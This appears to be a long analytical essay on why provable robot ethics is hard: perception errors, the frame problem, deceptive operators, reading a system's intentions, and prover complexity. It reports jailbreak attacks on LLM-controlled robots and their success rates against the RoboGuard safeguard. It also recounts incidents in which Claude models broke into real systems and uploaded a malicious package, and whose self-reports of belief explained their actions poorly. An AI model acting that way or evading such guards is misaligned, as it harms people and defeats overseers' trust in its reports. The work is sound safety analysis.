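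Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledged this gap and were working on versions of DCEC with probabilities. They needed these for more than sensors, since they hold that an agent's intentions depend partly on how likely it thinks success is. Most people would value winning a million dollars, for example, but don't intend to win it, because they know it's very unlikely. The 2017 formulas can record the value and the intention but not the estimated chance of success that connects them.

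By 2021 Bringsjord and colleagues had logics that attach a strength to each belief. In their paper on adjudication, they require a reasoner to use values beyond true, false and unknown, and to keep working when its information is inconsistent. They chose a simplified calculus in which a sensor report enters as a belief of the agent that sent it. This handles contradictory readings well, because "the drone believes that nobody is inside" doesn't imply that nobody is inside, and it is compatible with "the radar believes that somebody is inside".

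A separate program, the adjudicator, then has to decide what to believe. Its belief in a proposition φ can have four strengths:

- Level 1: at least one other agent believes φ.
- Level 2: level 1 holds, and believing φ is more reasonable than withholding judgment.
- Level 3: level 2 holds, and believing φ is more reasonable than believing ¬φ.
- Level 4: every agent believes φ.

Roughly speaking, one attitude is more reasonable than another if more agents hold it.

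Bringsjord and colleagues apply this to the NATO squad that must decide whether to destroy a former hospital. Who is inside determines whether the attack meets the margin that the doctrine of double effect requires. Four reports arrive one after another. The last column gives the strength of the adjudicator's belief that the margin is *not* met:

| Source | Report | What follows about the margin | Level |
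|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone | Nobody is inside | Not met | 3 |
| Low-altitude drone, faulty | Someone is both inside and not inside | No judgment | 2 |
| Wall-penetrating radar | Two people are assembling a weapon | Met | 1 |
| Low-altitude drone, repaired | The two are civilians, and the "weapon" is a car engine | Not met | 3 |

The adjudicator ends at level 3 and does not approve the attack. (The 2 in the second row appears to be a slip. At that point nobody believes that the margin is met, just as in the first row, so if the belief reaches level 2 it also reaches level 3.)

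The method handles the faulty drone well. The drone's report is a contradiction, so the adjudicator treats it as an abstention. The final verdict is also right, since the people inside are civilians, but it depends on a mistake. The high-altitude drone wrongly reported that the building was empty, and its report counts against the attack only because an empty building contains no terrorists. The two drones that outvote the radar disagree about the facts, and without the false report the vote would be tied. If the high-altitude drone had detected the two people and made the same error as the radar, the vote would have been two to one that the margin was met, and the adjudicator would have believed at level 3 that it was.

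Bringsjord and colleagues say that agents must support their reports with arguments, and that the adjudicator can disregard a report if another agent has a stronger argument. That would be a safeguard, but the four levels don't include it. They depend on how many agents hold each view, so five drones with the same defect would outvote one good radar.

Error rates would allow a better calculation. Suppose the radar is right 90 percent of the time and each drone 70 percent, that their errors are independent, and that the margin was equally likely to be met or not before the readings. The two drones' reports favor "not met" by (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4 to 1, and the radar's report favors "met" by 9 to 1. The probability that the margin is met is then about 62 percent, although most of the agents report otherwise. No responsible commander would destroy a building on those odds. Probabilities have an advantage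 over levels here because people can weigh a probability against what is at stake.

In the paper, Bringsjord and colleagues also answer the objection "But you leave aside the perception problem!" They reply that logicist reasoning begins in earnest only after other software has turned sense data into formulas. They admit that they "took liberties" by assuming that the drones and the radar had the necessary powers of perception, and they call perception research "outside our forte". They considered human-level perception in robots close to science fiction. This is a reasonable division of labor for a research group, but a hospital can't certify a robot on that basis until somebody has done the perception work.

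### Judging a scene with a vision-language model

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that machines could not work directly with natural language and would not be able to "for the foreseeable future". When roboticists were asked in 2009 why they didn't build Asimov's laws into their machines, they replied, "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues quote this reply in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and point out that designers can now give a robot its rules in plain English. Designers put the rules in the instructions for a vision-language model, a neural network that processes both images and text.

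Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark to test judgments much like Injurious(p, y). A typical question combines an image, a description of the situation and an instruction, and asks whether the instruction is undesirable. In one, a robot chef is preparing a meal for a waiting customer, and the instruction is to leave the kitchen with the stove on. When the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro this question and a list of rules, it answered that the instruction broke the rules, identified the relevant one, and suggested turning off the stove first. A prover could use such an answer as a premise.

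Staging such scenes with real robots would be dangerous, so the researchers generated many of them. They started with frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. A vision-language model proposed a hazardous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the new image, with instructions for each. Other, text-only questions came from hospital injury reports.

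The contexts are necessary because an image alone rarely shows whether an action is injurious. It may be fine for a robot assigned to demolish a wooden structure to pick up the chainsaw and cut the leg off the table, but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. Software that set Injurious from the camera image alone would have to assign it the same value for both robots.

Sermanet and colleagues report at best 84.3 percent agreement between a model's answers and human judgments. If a proof used one of those answers as a premise and disagreement counted as error, the lower bound on the guarantee would fall to about 84 percent, however reliable the other premises were. That probably overstates the problem, because people also disagree about what is desirable. The figure doesn't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. It also dates from early 2025, and models have improved a great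 deal since.

Rewording the rules can improve the score, as can using a better model. For one set of rules, agreement rose from 68.7 to 80.6 percent when the researchers amended the wording with an automatic procedure. The images had not changed, so much of the disagreement came from how the rules were written. This is a reason to keep the rules in a form that people can read and revise, which Sermanet and colleagues also recommend. Logicists want this too, although they would write the rules in formal logic.

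### Applying general rules to a particular room

A language model can also help at an earlier stage, by working out which concrete actions a general rule forbids in a particular place. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called RoboGuard that does this. It protects robots whose plans come from a language model. Attackers can often get such a model to produce a dangerous plan by disguising the request, which is called jailbreaking.

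RoboGuard works in four steps:

1. Before the robot starts, designers write safety rules in English and describe the actions that the robot can perform. In the experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, to harm nobody physically and to avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves, its mapping software builds a graph of regions and objects, which records where the robot can travel and which objects it can reach from each region.
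3. A second language model, which receives no messages from the robot's users, reads the rules and the graph. It reasons step by step and translates each rule into a formula of linear temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually".
4. Ordinary software checks the proposed plan against these formulas. If the plan satisfies them, the robot may carry it out. If not, the software replaces it with behavior that does.

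Suppose the graph shows a person in region 2 and a user orders the robot to ram that person. The second model might output □¬goto(region_2), which means "never go to region 2". Checking a plan against this formula is trivial, because goto(region_2) either occurs in the plan or doesn't. The logic no longer requires a predicate for "injurious", because the difficult judgment now happens in the third step, where the language model determines what "harm nobody" requires in this room.

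Ravichandran and colleagues prove, for the fourth step, that the result is safe "as determined by the safety specifications" whatever plan the robot's language model proposes. They add that real safety therefore depends on whether those specifications match what the designers consider safe. The theorem has the same form as the earlier results that verify an agent's choices relative to its beliefs.

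To find out how often the specifications were good enough, the researchers tried to make the robot do seven kinds of harm, including blocking an emergency exit, knocking a shelf onto a bystander and finding a weapon. They worded each request in ten ways and tested it in three kinds of simulated surroundings, which makes 210 trials for each attack. Both language models were versions of GPT-4o:

| Attack | Succeeds without RoboGuard | Succeeds with RoboGuard |
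|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard jailbreaking template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated jailbreaking | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated jailbreaking with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2% |

This is a large improvement, but judging by the third row, about one dangerous plan in 40 still got past the guard. The checking software enforces whatever formulas it receives, so the researchers trace these failures to the language model that wrote the formulas. The model had trouble with complicated requirements, such as those involving time, and with subtle ones, such as recognizing that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The theorem was equally true in every version tested, but attacks in the office-building tests succeeded 12.8 percent of the time, instead of 4.3 percent, when the researchers prevented the model from reasoning step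 by step. When they also made its answers more random, the figure was 25.7 percent.

The team also put RoboGuard on a wheeled Jackal robot with a camera and a laser scanner. None of the 35 jailbreaking attacks succeeded, and the robot completed all ten harmless tasks. Ravichandran and colleagues say the result was better than in simulation because they could create harder situations in simulation. Chance may have helped too. If 5 percent of such attacks succeeded on average and the trials were independent, there would be a one in six chance of no successes in 35. Similarly, a guard that wrongly blocked one harmless task in ten would have about a 35 percent chance of passing all ten.

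In one physical test, Ravichandran and colleagues told the robot to find a person and collide with them. At first there was nobody on the map, so RoboGuard wrote no restrictions and allowed the robot to explore. When the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard wrote a formula that kept the robot away. So if the software overlooks a person, the check in the fourth step will approve a plan that runs them over. The researchers list the need for an accurate map as their first limitation and say that perception needs separate safeguards.

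The simulated trials could not measure this risk because the experimenters supplied the maps. The 2.3 percent therefore includes mistakes in applying the rules but not mistakes in mapping the room. One dangerous plan in 40 passes even when the map is correct. If the mapping software also missed one person in a hundred, the two error rates would add up, and as many as 3.5 percent of dangerous plans could get through.

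## Foreseeing consequences and judging words and intentions

A robot with perfect sensors could still reason from false premises. Ethical rules depend on the effects of actions and on what people say and intend, and software must infer much of this from sensor data. A camera can show that H1's bed stands next to a ventilator, but not that moving the bed will unplug the ventilator. It also cannot show whether a nurse who says the doctor has changed a dose is telling the truth.

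Gordon Briggs of Tufts University argued in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012) that a robot with a perfect ethical reasoner could still act unethically. The robot would have to turn its perceptions and background knowledge into the reasoner's inputs, such as whether a soldier is surrendering, and it could make a mistake at that stage.

### A robot with one rule

Briggs imagines a robot whose only ethical rule is not to "knock down a soda can tower that does not belong to your operator". The robot is in a room with a few towers of different colors and knows who owns each. The operator owns all except the red one, whose owner is absent. A perfect reasoner for a single rule is trivial to write, so any violation must come from the reasoner's inputs.

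Briggs invented the robots, the tricks and the outcomes in this thought experiment, and tested none of them on a machine. The scenario can show how such a robot might fail, but not how often.

A robot called M1 refuses an order to knock down a red tower. The operator then uses simple movement commands to place M1 in front of the tower and tells it to go straight. M1 plows into the tower, because none of its rules connects going straight with a tower's fall. Its programmers can easily add such a rule, but it might not cover cases where the red tower is hidden behind another or a neighboring tower topples onto it. If M1 could also throw things or repaint towers, it would need many more rules.

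M1 obeys unless it can derive a prohibition. Under the 2006 proposal, a robot would first have to prove that going straight is permissible, and therefore that the red tower will still be standing afterwards. In ordinary first-order logic, a robot with no rules about the effects of going straight could not prove this, so it would stop and consult its overseers. Whether it keeps this advantage over M1 depends on how its logic treats what an action leaves unchanged.

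### The frame problem

The frame problem began as the problem of describing in logic what actions do without also listing everything they don't do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: painting an object changes its color, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden. The two rules don't imply that the object is still blue, because they leave open whether moving it also changed its color.

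One remedy is to add a *frame axiom*, which states, for example, that moving an object doesn't change its color. But most actions don't change most properties, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N such axioms. A hospital robot with 50 actions and 200 properties to track would need nearly 10,000.

Logicians replaced these lists with a default, the common-sense law of inertia: a property stays as it was unless there is evidence that an action changes it. The default must yield when someone adds an exception, such as that moving an object into a pot of paint changes its color. Classical logic can't express this, because new premises never cancel an old conclusion. Researchers therefore developed *non-monotonic* logics, in which they can. The Encyclopedia calls the narrow problem "more-or-less solved".

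The Rensselaer group benefits from this work. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that provability in their calculus is non-monotonic because the calculus includes the event calculus. Their trolley axioms also specify what actions do not change.

For a robot like M1, however, the solution has a cost. Suppose its logic uses the law of inertia, and nobody has written that going straight can knock down a tower:

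1. The red tower is standing at time t.
2. The robot goes straight at time t.
3. No axiom implies that going straight ends the tower's standing.
4. So the red tower is standing at time t + 1.

With the default, the missing rule lets the robot prove the false conclusion that driving into the tower is harmless, so it drives into the tower. In classical logic, the missing rule would have made the proof fail, and the robot would have stopped. Removing the default would not help much, because the robot could then prove hardly anything about the next moment and would have to consult people about every movement.

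The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the frame problem went deeper than this. His essay *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) describes a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery. It knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not inferred that moving the wagon will move the bomb too.

Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls. The designers' next model, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones, and its bomb explodes while it is still listing the irrelevant ones.

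Briggs adapts this story to ethics. If the robot has too few rules about effects, a malicious operator can exploit the gaps, but adding enough rules to close them gives the robot too many possible tricks to check. A robotic weapon might be working through millions of them while an enemy attacks. Briggs fears that decision-makers would respond by leaving ethical controls out. The roboticist Ron Arkin has proposed letting an operator override the controls after entering credentials, so that investigators could later identify who did it. Briggs points out that this would also deal with the overload. But it would hand the decision to the operator, who in this scenario is the person trying to misuse the robot.

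Language models have eased both halves of the dilemma. A current model asked about the wagon would readily mention the bomb, and Gemini identified the danger of leaving a stove on in the ASIMOV benchmark. A robot could ask such a model for the likely side effects of an action and give the prover only those. But the list would be another uncertain premise, and under the law of inertia the prover would infer that any side effect missing from the list would not happen.

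Omissions are hard to avoid because designers can't foresee every situation. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, imagines a vacuum-cleaning robot that starts up while a cat is sitting on it, causing the cat to leap off and sprain an ankle. In another example, a safety feature makes a warehouse robot stop suddenly to avoid a worker, who runs into it and gets hurt.

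### When the operator lies

Briggs next lets the operator talk to the robot, and the programmers change how much it believes:

| Robot | What it believes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| GI-1 ("gullible idiot") | Everything the operator says | The operator says that its sensor is broken and the red tower is really green. It knocks the tower down. |
| GI-2 | Its own working sensors first, then the operator | The operator says that the former owner has given the red tower away. It knocks the tower down. |
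| GI/PS-1 ("paranoid skeptic") | Nothing the operator says after an unethical order | The operator can't trick it, but it also ignores honest users who mixed up two towers. |

GI-2 fails because ownership isn't visible, so no improvement to its camera would show whether the red tower had a new owner. GI/PS-1 is safer but soon becomes useless. If a nurse gave such a robot 50 orders a day and one in 100 was an honest mistake, it would stop obeying the nurse about every two days.

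To avoid this, Briggs argues, the robot must distinguish people who intend to break a rule from those who don't. It needs to know three things about the operator, all of which the deontic cognitive event calculus has operators to express:

- The operator knows that it is unethical to knock down a tower one doesn't own. (K, for knowledge)
- The operator knows that this command will destroy such a tower. (K again)
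- The operator still wants the robot to carry out the command. (D, for desire)

This is a point in favor of the Rensselaer logic, since a system that can't represent what other people know and want could not express the question. The robot would still have difficulty finding out whether the formulas are true. It can ask, but both an honest user and a liar would say sorry on hearing that the tower is in the way. Briggs concedes that it is hard to judge whether people are trustworthy from their own statements, and offers no full solution. The footnotes mention one promising line of research, by Bridewell and Isaac, on how doctors assess patients who may be lying to obtain painkillers.

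The robot needs to know the operator's intentions to decide whether to keep trusting the operator, but not to protect the tower, because knocking it down is wrong under the rule whether the order is malicious or mistaken. It wouldn't have to trust the operator about facts it could check in an independent record. A register of owners would have defeated the trick that fooled GI-2, and a hospital robot could check a claimed change of dose against the prescribing system. Hospitals already take this approach with people by requiring a second nurse to witness a dose of a controlled drug. Records don't help when the fact is a state of mind, such as whether a soldier means to surrender.

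Briggs concludes that ethical reasoning is "necessary" for ethical behavior but "not sufficient". The scenario is good evidence that reasoning is not sufficient, since every robot reasons correctly from its one rule and most still break that rule. It is weaker evidence that reasoning is necessary, because a robot with a single rule has almost nothing to reason about.

Three years later, Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, demonstrated refusals on a real Nao robot. In their rules, a robot adopts a goal φ if it is obliged to achieve φ and is not permitted to refrain:

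obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

A robot is obliged to do what its supervisor wishes, but it may refuse if doing so risks harming anyone. When a person tells the Nao robot to walk forward at the edge of a surface, its sonar detects no support ahead, so it refuses. When ordered again, it objects that walking is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it and repeats the order, and it walks.

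The programmers had allowed for exceptions to the rule about edges, but none of the published rules tests whether the person is able or willing to catch the robot. So a real robot had much the same weakness as the imaginary GI-2. It could use its sensors to detect a false statement about the edge, but not to detect a false promise to catch it. Briggs and Scheutz present the exchange as a proof of concept and call for more systematic tests. A later overview, *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, still describes such conversations as "rudimentary".

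Language models are much better at working out what people mean. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a small language model as it read 120 messages. The classifier could identify the speaker's intent in wordings it had not seen before, while one that used only the words did no better than chance. This ability would help when a user names the wrong tower by mistake, but it helps less when a user lies, because a liar's meaning is often clear.

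People can also supply a false premise without meaning to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also found biased reasoning and recklessness, so it does not regard the incidents as simply the result of an innocent false belief. When separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 were shown the evidence from its incident piece by piece, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions.

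### What the robot itself intends

The doctrine of double effect permits a harm only if the agent doesn't intend it, so a prover that applies the doctrine needs facts about the robot's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate this with two self-driving systems, d₁ and d₂, which have the same utilities and available actions. But d₂ has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Each has to hit either a human or a dog, and hits the dog. Under the doctrine, d₁ acts permissibly and d₂ does not, though a bystander would see no difference between their actions.

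They conclude that a complete black box, which takes in percepts and puts out actions, is "impossible to verify" against the doctrine. People could program it to state its intentions, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that this would mean relying on its "honest reporting of its internal states". They therefore set a minimum standard, the Gray Box Requirement. For any system a and any time t, people must be able to assert the following whenever it is true:

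- I(a, t, φ) or ¬I(a, t, φ): the system intends φ, or does not intend it.
- O(a, t, σ, ¬φ): in situation σ, the system is forbidden to bring about φ.

(The second formula is printed with the same stray ¬ as condition F1.)

The words "whenever it is true" matter because the condition against intending harm, F3b, is satisfied if nobody can derive a harmful intention, even if the system has one. Suppose d₂ reveals that it intends to spare the human but not that it wants to kill the dog. The prover derives a good intention and no bad one, so the action passes.

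A planner with an explicit goal easily meets the requirement. So do the rational agents that Fisher and colleagues verify, because their programs store intentions as data. Systems that maximize a reward have more difficulty meeting it, because maximizing the reward is their only goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest giving such a system explicit goal states as well. The prover could then access the goal, but the goal might not explain the system's conduct. For example, if d₂ earned reward for every dog it hit, an added goal of reaching the airport would not reveal that incentive.

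"Impossible to verify" is too strong if evidence short of proof counts. Testers could run both systems in a simulator and add an empty third lane. Then d₁ would take the empty lane and d₂ would still hit the dog. This test provides only inductive evidence, but it distinguishes the two systems without inspecting their internals.

Anthropic used a similar method on Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Researchers edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, then reran the model from points within it. The model wrote more often that its surroundings might be real, but it took the same actions about as often as before. It abandoned its original route to the upload only when the researchers stated outright in the record that the target was real. So its stated belief that it was in a simulation explained its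 actions poorly.

Anthropic accepted that explanation in July, but in September it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's reports of its own beliefs. Admissions of possible harm also appeared in 27 percent of the model's answers when it was told they were private, and in 13 percent otherwise. This supports the worry about honest reporting that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord raised nine years earlier.

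### Reading goals inside a learned model

If self-reports are unreliable, researchers can try to read a model's goals from its internal activations. In the most direct attempt, *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a language model programming tasks with two to four steps. They identified 122 attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) whose output encodes the next step. They then fed this output into a separate run of the same model and asked it what operation was under way.

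Three tokens before the model began to write a step, the descriptions matched the code it went on to write more than 90 percent of the time, with credit for partial matches. The encoding also influenced what the model did. When the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the task description, the model switched to the substituted step in about 94 percent of cases. The model appears to work out its goal again from the text as it writes, so reading the goal once at the start of a task would not be enough. This finding fits well with the Gray Box Requirement, which calls for access at any time.

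These results contradict any claim that learned models must remain black boxes. But the prompts in the programming tests listed the steps, and a safety check is most needed for goals that nobody wrote down. When the model had to infer an unstated rule from examples, the method described the rule correctly in only 36 percent of cases on average. If it detected harmful intentions at that rate, it would miss 64 out of 100, and those would satisfy F3b. In ordinary conversation, the descriptions did not always match what the model then wrote.

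A description of the next step may also not be enough to apply the doctrine of double effect. Just before the collision, "steering toward the dog" might accurately describe either car. The doctrine depends on why the car is steering that way, and the programming experiments didn't test whether the method can tell a purpose from a foreseen side effect.

These tools may also work less well in real use than in the laboratory. Researchers commonly test them on models in which they have implanted a hidden behavior, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that the results may not transfer to behaviors that arise naturally. One such tool, the *activation oracle*, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle trained on a model with a hidden concept can learn not to report that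 concept. If the concept were a harmful intention, the prover would receive no formula about it and would approve the action.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective fact about what an agent's goal is. They ask whether a mouse that runs toward cheese wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Its behavior may fit all three, and they see no general way to tell a goal from a slightly more specific one. They conclude that attributing a goal only indicates how well a particular model of the agent fits its behavior.

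This is a serious difficulty for the doctrine, because its verdict can change with how the intention is described. One could say that d₁ intends to hit the dog, or that it intends to steer away from the human and foresees that it will hit the dog. The empty lane resolves that case, since d₁ avoids the dog when it can, but it doesn't resolve every case. Someone who pushes P3 in front of the trolley would also rather use a brake, and could claim to intend only that a heavy body block the track. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program forbids the push anyway, because condition F4 doesn't depend on what the agent intends.

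## Whether a proof can be found in time

Even if all its premises are true, a robot must finish its proof before it has to act. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues named speed as one of the threats to their program and wrote of a "legendarily strong tension between expressiveness and efficiency". A computer may need longer to reason in a more expressive logic, and ethics needs a very expressive one.

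### How hard the search can be

Computer scientists judge the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. Suppose a program decides whether one propositional formula follows from others by trying every combination of true and false for their letters. With 30 letters there are about a billion combinations (2³⁰), and a computer that tries a billion per second finishes in about a second. With 60 letters, the same computer needs about 37 years. A problem is tractable if the time and memory it needs grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. Trying every combination takes exponential time, which grows faster than any polynomial.

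Cleverer methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast on every input. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that propositional satisfiability, the problem of whether some combination of truth values makes a formula true, is NP-complete. That puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no method can solve any of these quickly on every input. This matters for proofs because P follows from Φ exactly when the formulas in Φ and ¬P cannot all be true together.

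In richer logics the search gets harder. A formula is valid if it is true in every situation:

| Problem | What the logic adds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Can a propositional formula be true? | Whole sentences joined by "and", "or", "not" | NP-complete |
| Is a formula valid in the modal logics K, T or S4? | An operator such as "ought" or "knows" | PSPACE-complete |
| Is a formula about several agents valid, if it can mention common knowledge? | "Everyone knows that everyone knows that …" | EXPTIME-complete |
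| Is a first-order formula valid? | Predicates, "for all", "there exists" | Undecidable |

PSPACE problems need only a polynomial amount of memory, but the known methods for the hardest of them take exponential time. Every method for an EXPTIME-complete problem provably takes more than polynomial time on some inputs. Richard Ladner proved the PSPACE result for K, T and S4 in 1977, and it extends to standard deontic logic, which lies between K and S4. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses published the EXPTIME result for common knowledge in 1992. It is relevant to the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), which has a common-knowledge operator.

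Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that first-order logic is undecidable. Still, any statement that follows from a set of first-order axioms has a proof, so a program that works through all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find it. If there is no proof, the program may search forever.

DCEC contains first-order logic, so it is undecidable too. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that they "will eventually run into efficiency issues" for this reason, and suggest a library of common proof patterns to shorten searches. Such a library can make familiar proofs much faster to find, but DCEC remains undecidable.

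Yuko Murakami had shown that the logic used in the intensive-care example is decidable. But in 2014 François Schwarzentruber and Caroline Semmling proved that satisfiability is undecidable for a related logic, a fragment of "sees to it that" logic from which logicians build deontic versions. Designers who add one more operator may therefore turn a search that always ends into one that might never end.

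### Hard cases and ordinary cases

All these results describe the worst inputs of a given size, and ordinary inputs can be far easier. Programs for propositional satisfiability routinely solve industrial problems with millions of variables. Many rules on a hospital ward also have the simple form "if these conditions hold, then so does that one". A computer can derive every consequence of propositional rules of this form in time proportional to their total length. The proof that a robot may give a prescribed drug to the person in bed 4 takes only a few steps, and the worst-case results don't imply that it is hard to find.

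Worst-case results do rule out a guarantee that every first-order query will get a correct answer within a time limit calculated from its length. If a program could calculate such a limit, it could search for a proof until it reached the limit and correctly answer "no" if it found none. First-order logic would then be decidable, which it is not. Some short sets of axioms therefore have consequences whose shortest proofs are enormously long.

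Proof length can be a problem even in propositional logic. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the method used in the Rensselaer group's provers, needs exponentially long proofs for an obvious statement. In hospital terms, the statement is that if there are more patients than beds, the patients can't each have their own bed. A different proof system allows a short proof, so the choice of system matters as well as the speed of the computer.

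Engineers could time the prover on thousands of typical queries and find that it nearly always answers within a tenth of a second. This would be good evidence that the robot is fast enough, but Bringsjord and colleagues consider evidence from past cases too weak a basis for trusting software. The timings would also be little help in predicting how long the robot would take if a hostile user looked for requests that slow it down.

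### What a timeout means

If a prover has two seconds to answer and runs out of time, the timeout doesn't show whether a proof exists. The prover might have found one a moment later. The designers therefore have to decide beforehand what the robot does when the prover gives no answer.

If the robot may act only with a proof of permission, as in the 2006 proposal, it freezes. If it may act unless there is a proof of prohibition, it goes ahead, even where the code forbids the action and the proof of that was merely slow:

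| Status of the action under the code | Permission needs a proof | Prohibition needs a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible, but the prover times out | The robot freezes | The robot rightly acts |
| Forbidden, but the prover times out | The robot rightly holds back | The robot wrongly acts |

Suppose a robot considers 500 actions a day, its code forbids 1% of them, and the prover times out on 1% of the permissible actions and 1% of the forbidden ones. Under the permission rule, the robot freezes on about five permissible actions a day. Under the prohibition rule, it does something forbidden about once every 20 days. A ward could tolerate the interruptions if a nurse is nearby, but a forbidden action could kill a patient.

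The permission rule looks much less safe in a moving car. A car that freezes its controls keeps moving, and it may hit something without a proof that doing so was permissible. The 2006 remedy for an unsettled question is to consult people, which takes even longer than running the prover.

A second program could search for a counter-model while the prover searches for a proof. If it finds one, no proof exists and the robot can stop waiting. Bringsjord and colleagues recommended Paradox, a program that looks for finite counter-models. But three harmless axioms about time can all be true only if there are infinitely many moments: every moment has a later one, no moment is later than itself, and if one moment is later than a second and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third. If a robot's general axioms include these three, Paradox will never find a counter-model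 to anything, and both programs can run until the time is up.

### Conditions that require there to be no proof

The formal doctrine of double effect combines both rules. Conditions F2, F3a and F4 require proofs, but F1 and F3b require that nobody can derive a prohibition or an intention to harm.

No general procedure can confirm, for every formula that does not follow from a set of axioms, that it does not follow. If one could, running it alongside an ordinary proof search would eventually give an answer for every formula. The two together would decide first-order logic, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible.

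In practice, a robot would have to treat a long enough unsuccessful search as a pass. Suppose R2 is about to give H2 a painkiller, and it is easy to prove that the drug will relieve the pain. The drug contains an ingredient that reacts dangerously with a medicine H2 took this morning under another brand name. The prohibition follows from the axioms, but only through a chain of facts about brands, ingredients and reactions. If the prover proves the benefit but runs out of time on that chain, R2 will count F1 as satisfied and the action will pass.

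A counter-model could confirm F1 in some cases. This is harder for DCEC, whose operators get their meaning from rules of inference. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not specify what would make "R2 ought not to give the drug" false in a situation, so someone would first have to devise a suitable kind of model.

A better repair is to require a proof of some other statement instead of relying on the absence of a proof. Govindarajulu and colleagues partly did this in 2019, in an informal statement of the doctrine that also covers self-sacrifice. Their version requires the agent to *believe* that the action is not forbidden. A prover can establish this by deriving the belief, and a timeout then counts against the action. The condition on harmful intentions is still stated negatively. But if a robot keeps a complete list of its current goals, and one axiom states that it intends nothing else, a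 prover can derive that it does not intend the harm. This works for a planner with explicit goals but much less well for a neural network.

Nesting these questions is also a problem, because the formal doctrine refers to what can and cannot be proved and so lies outside the language of DCEC. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that, therefore, an agent might not know that its own action satisfies the doctrine, even if someone examining the whole system can tell.

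### How ShadowProver searches

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues considered it "key" to encode their logics in first-order logic, because first-order provers were powerful and improving every year. By 2017 Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote that encoding all the rules of a modal logic this way was accurate but sometimes "excruciatingly slow". The fastest alternative, which treats "knows" as an ordinary predicate, leads to contradictions. ShadowProver is a compromise between the two.

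The 2019 paper describes the method for a small part of DCEC with operators for belief, obligation and goals. The program sorts formulas into three levels. Level 0 contains formulas built only from whole sentences, level 1 those with predicates or quantifiers, and level 2 those with operators such as "believes". To *shadow* a formula to level 1 is to replace every part of it above that level with a single letter. The search then goes like this:

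1. Shadow the axioms and the goal to level 1.
2. Give the result to a first-order prover. If it finds a proof, return the proof.
3. If not, apply the special rules for belief and obligation to the original formulas wherever they fit, and add the results to the axioms.
4. Reason forward inside each agent's beliefs, as if these were a separate set of axioms, and add those results too.
5. If steps 3 and 4 have added nothing new, return "fail". Otherwise, go back to step 1.

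In an example from the paper, the axioms are that John believes he is happy and that John believes he is smiling, and the goal is to prove that John believes he is both. Step 1 replaces these three formulas with the unrelated letters p, q and r, so the first-order prover cannot derive r from p and q. In step 4 the program reasons from John's beliefs, combines "happy" and "smiling", and adds the combined belief to the axioms. In the next round this belief is replaced with r, which matches the goal, so the search succeeds.

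The result that matters for F1 and F3b is "fail", and a justified "fail" is difficult to obtain. Step 2 relies on a prover that returns "fail" whenever there is no first-order proof. No such program can exist, so a real prover must sometimes stop at a time limit. Step 5 may also never take effect, because the rule for belief carries conclusions forward to any later moment and the calculus has infinitely many moments. Two beliefs that can be combined now can therefore produce new formulas forever, unless the programmer limits which moments count.

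The sketch can also miss proofs. Suppose an axiom states that, for each x, the robot believes that x is a patient: ∀x B(r, t, Patient(x)). The rules of DCEC allow H1 to be substituted for x, but shadowing turns B(r, t, Patient(x)) and B(r, t, Patient(h1)) into two unrelated letters. Unless step 3 or 4 supplies the missing instance, the program will not prove that the robot believes H1 is a patient.

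Govindarajulu and colleagues have not yet proved that the algorithm is sound, meaning that it returns only genuine proofs, or complete, meaning that it finds a proof whenever one exists. They also have no benchmark results, because there was no other prover for DCEC to compare the algorithm with. They plan to isolate parts of the logic in which comparison is possible.

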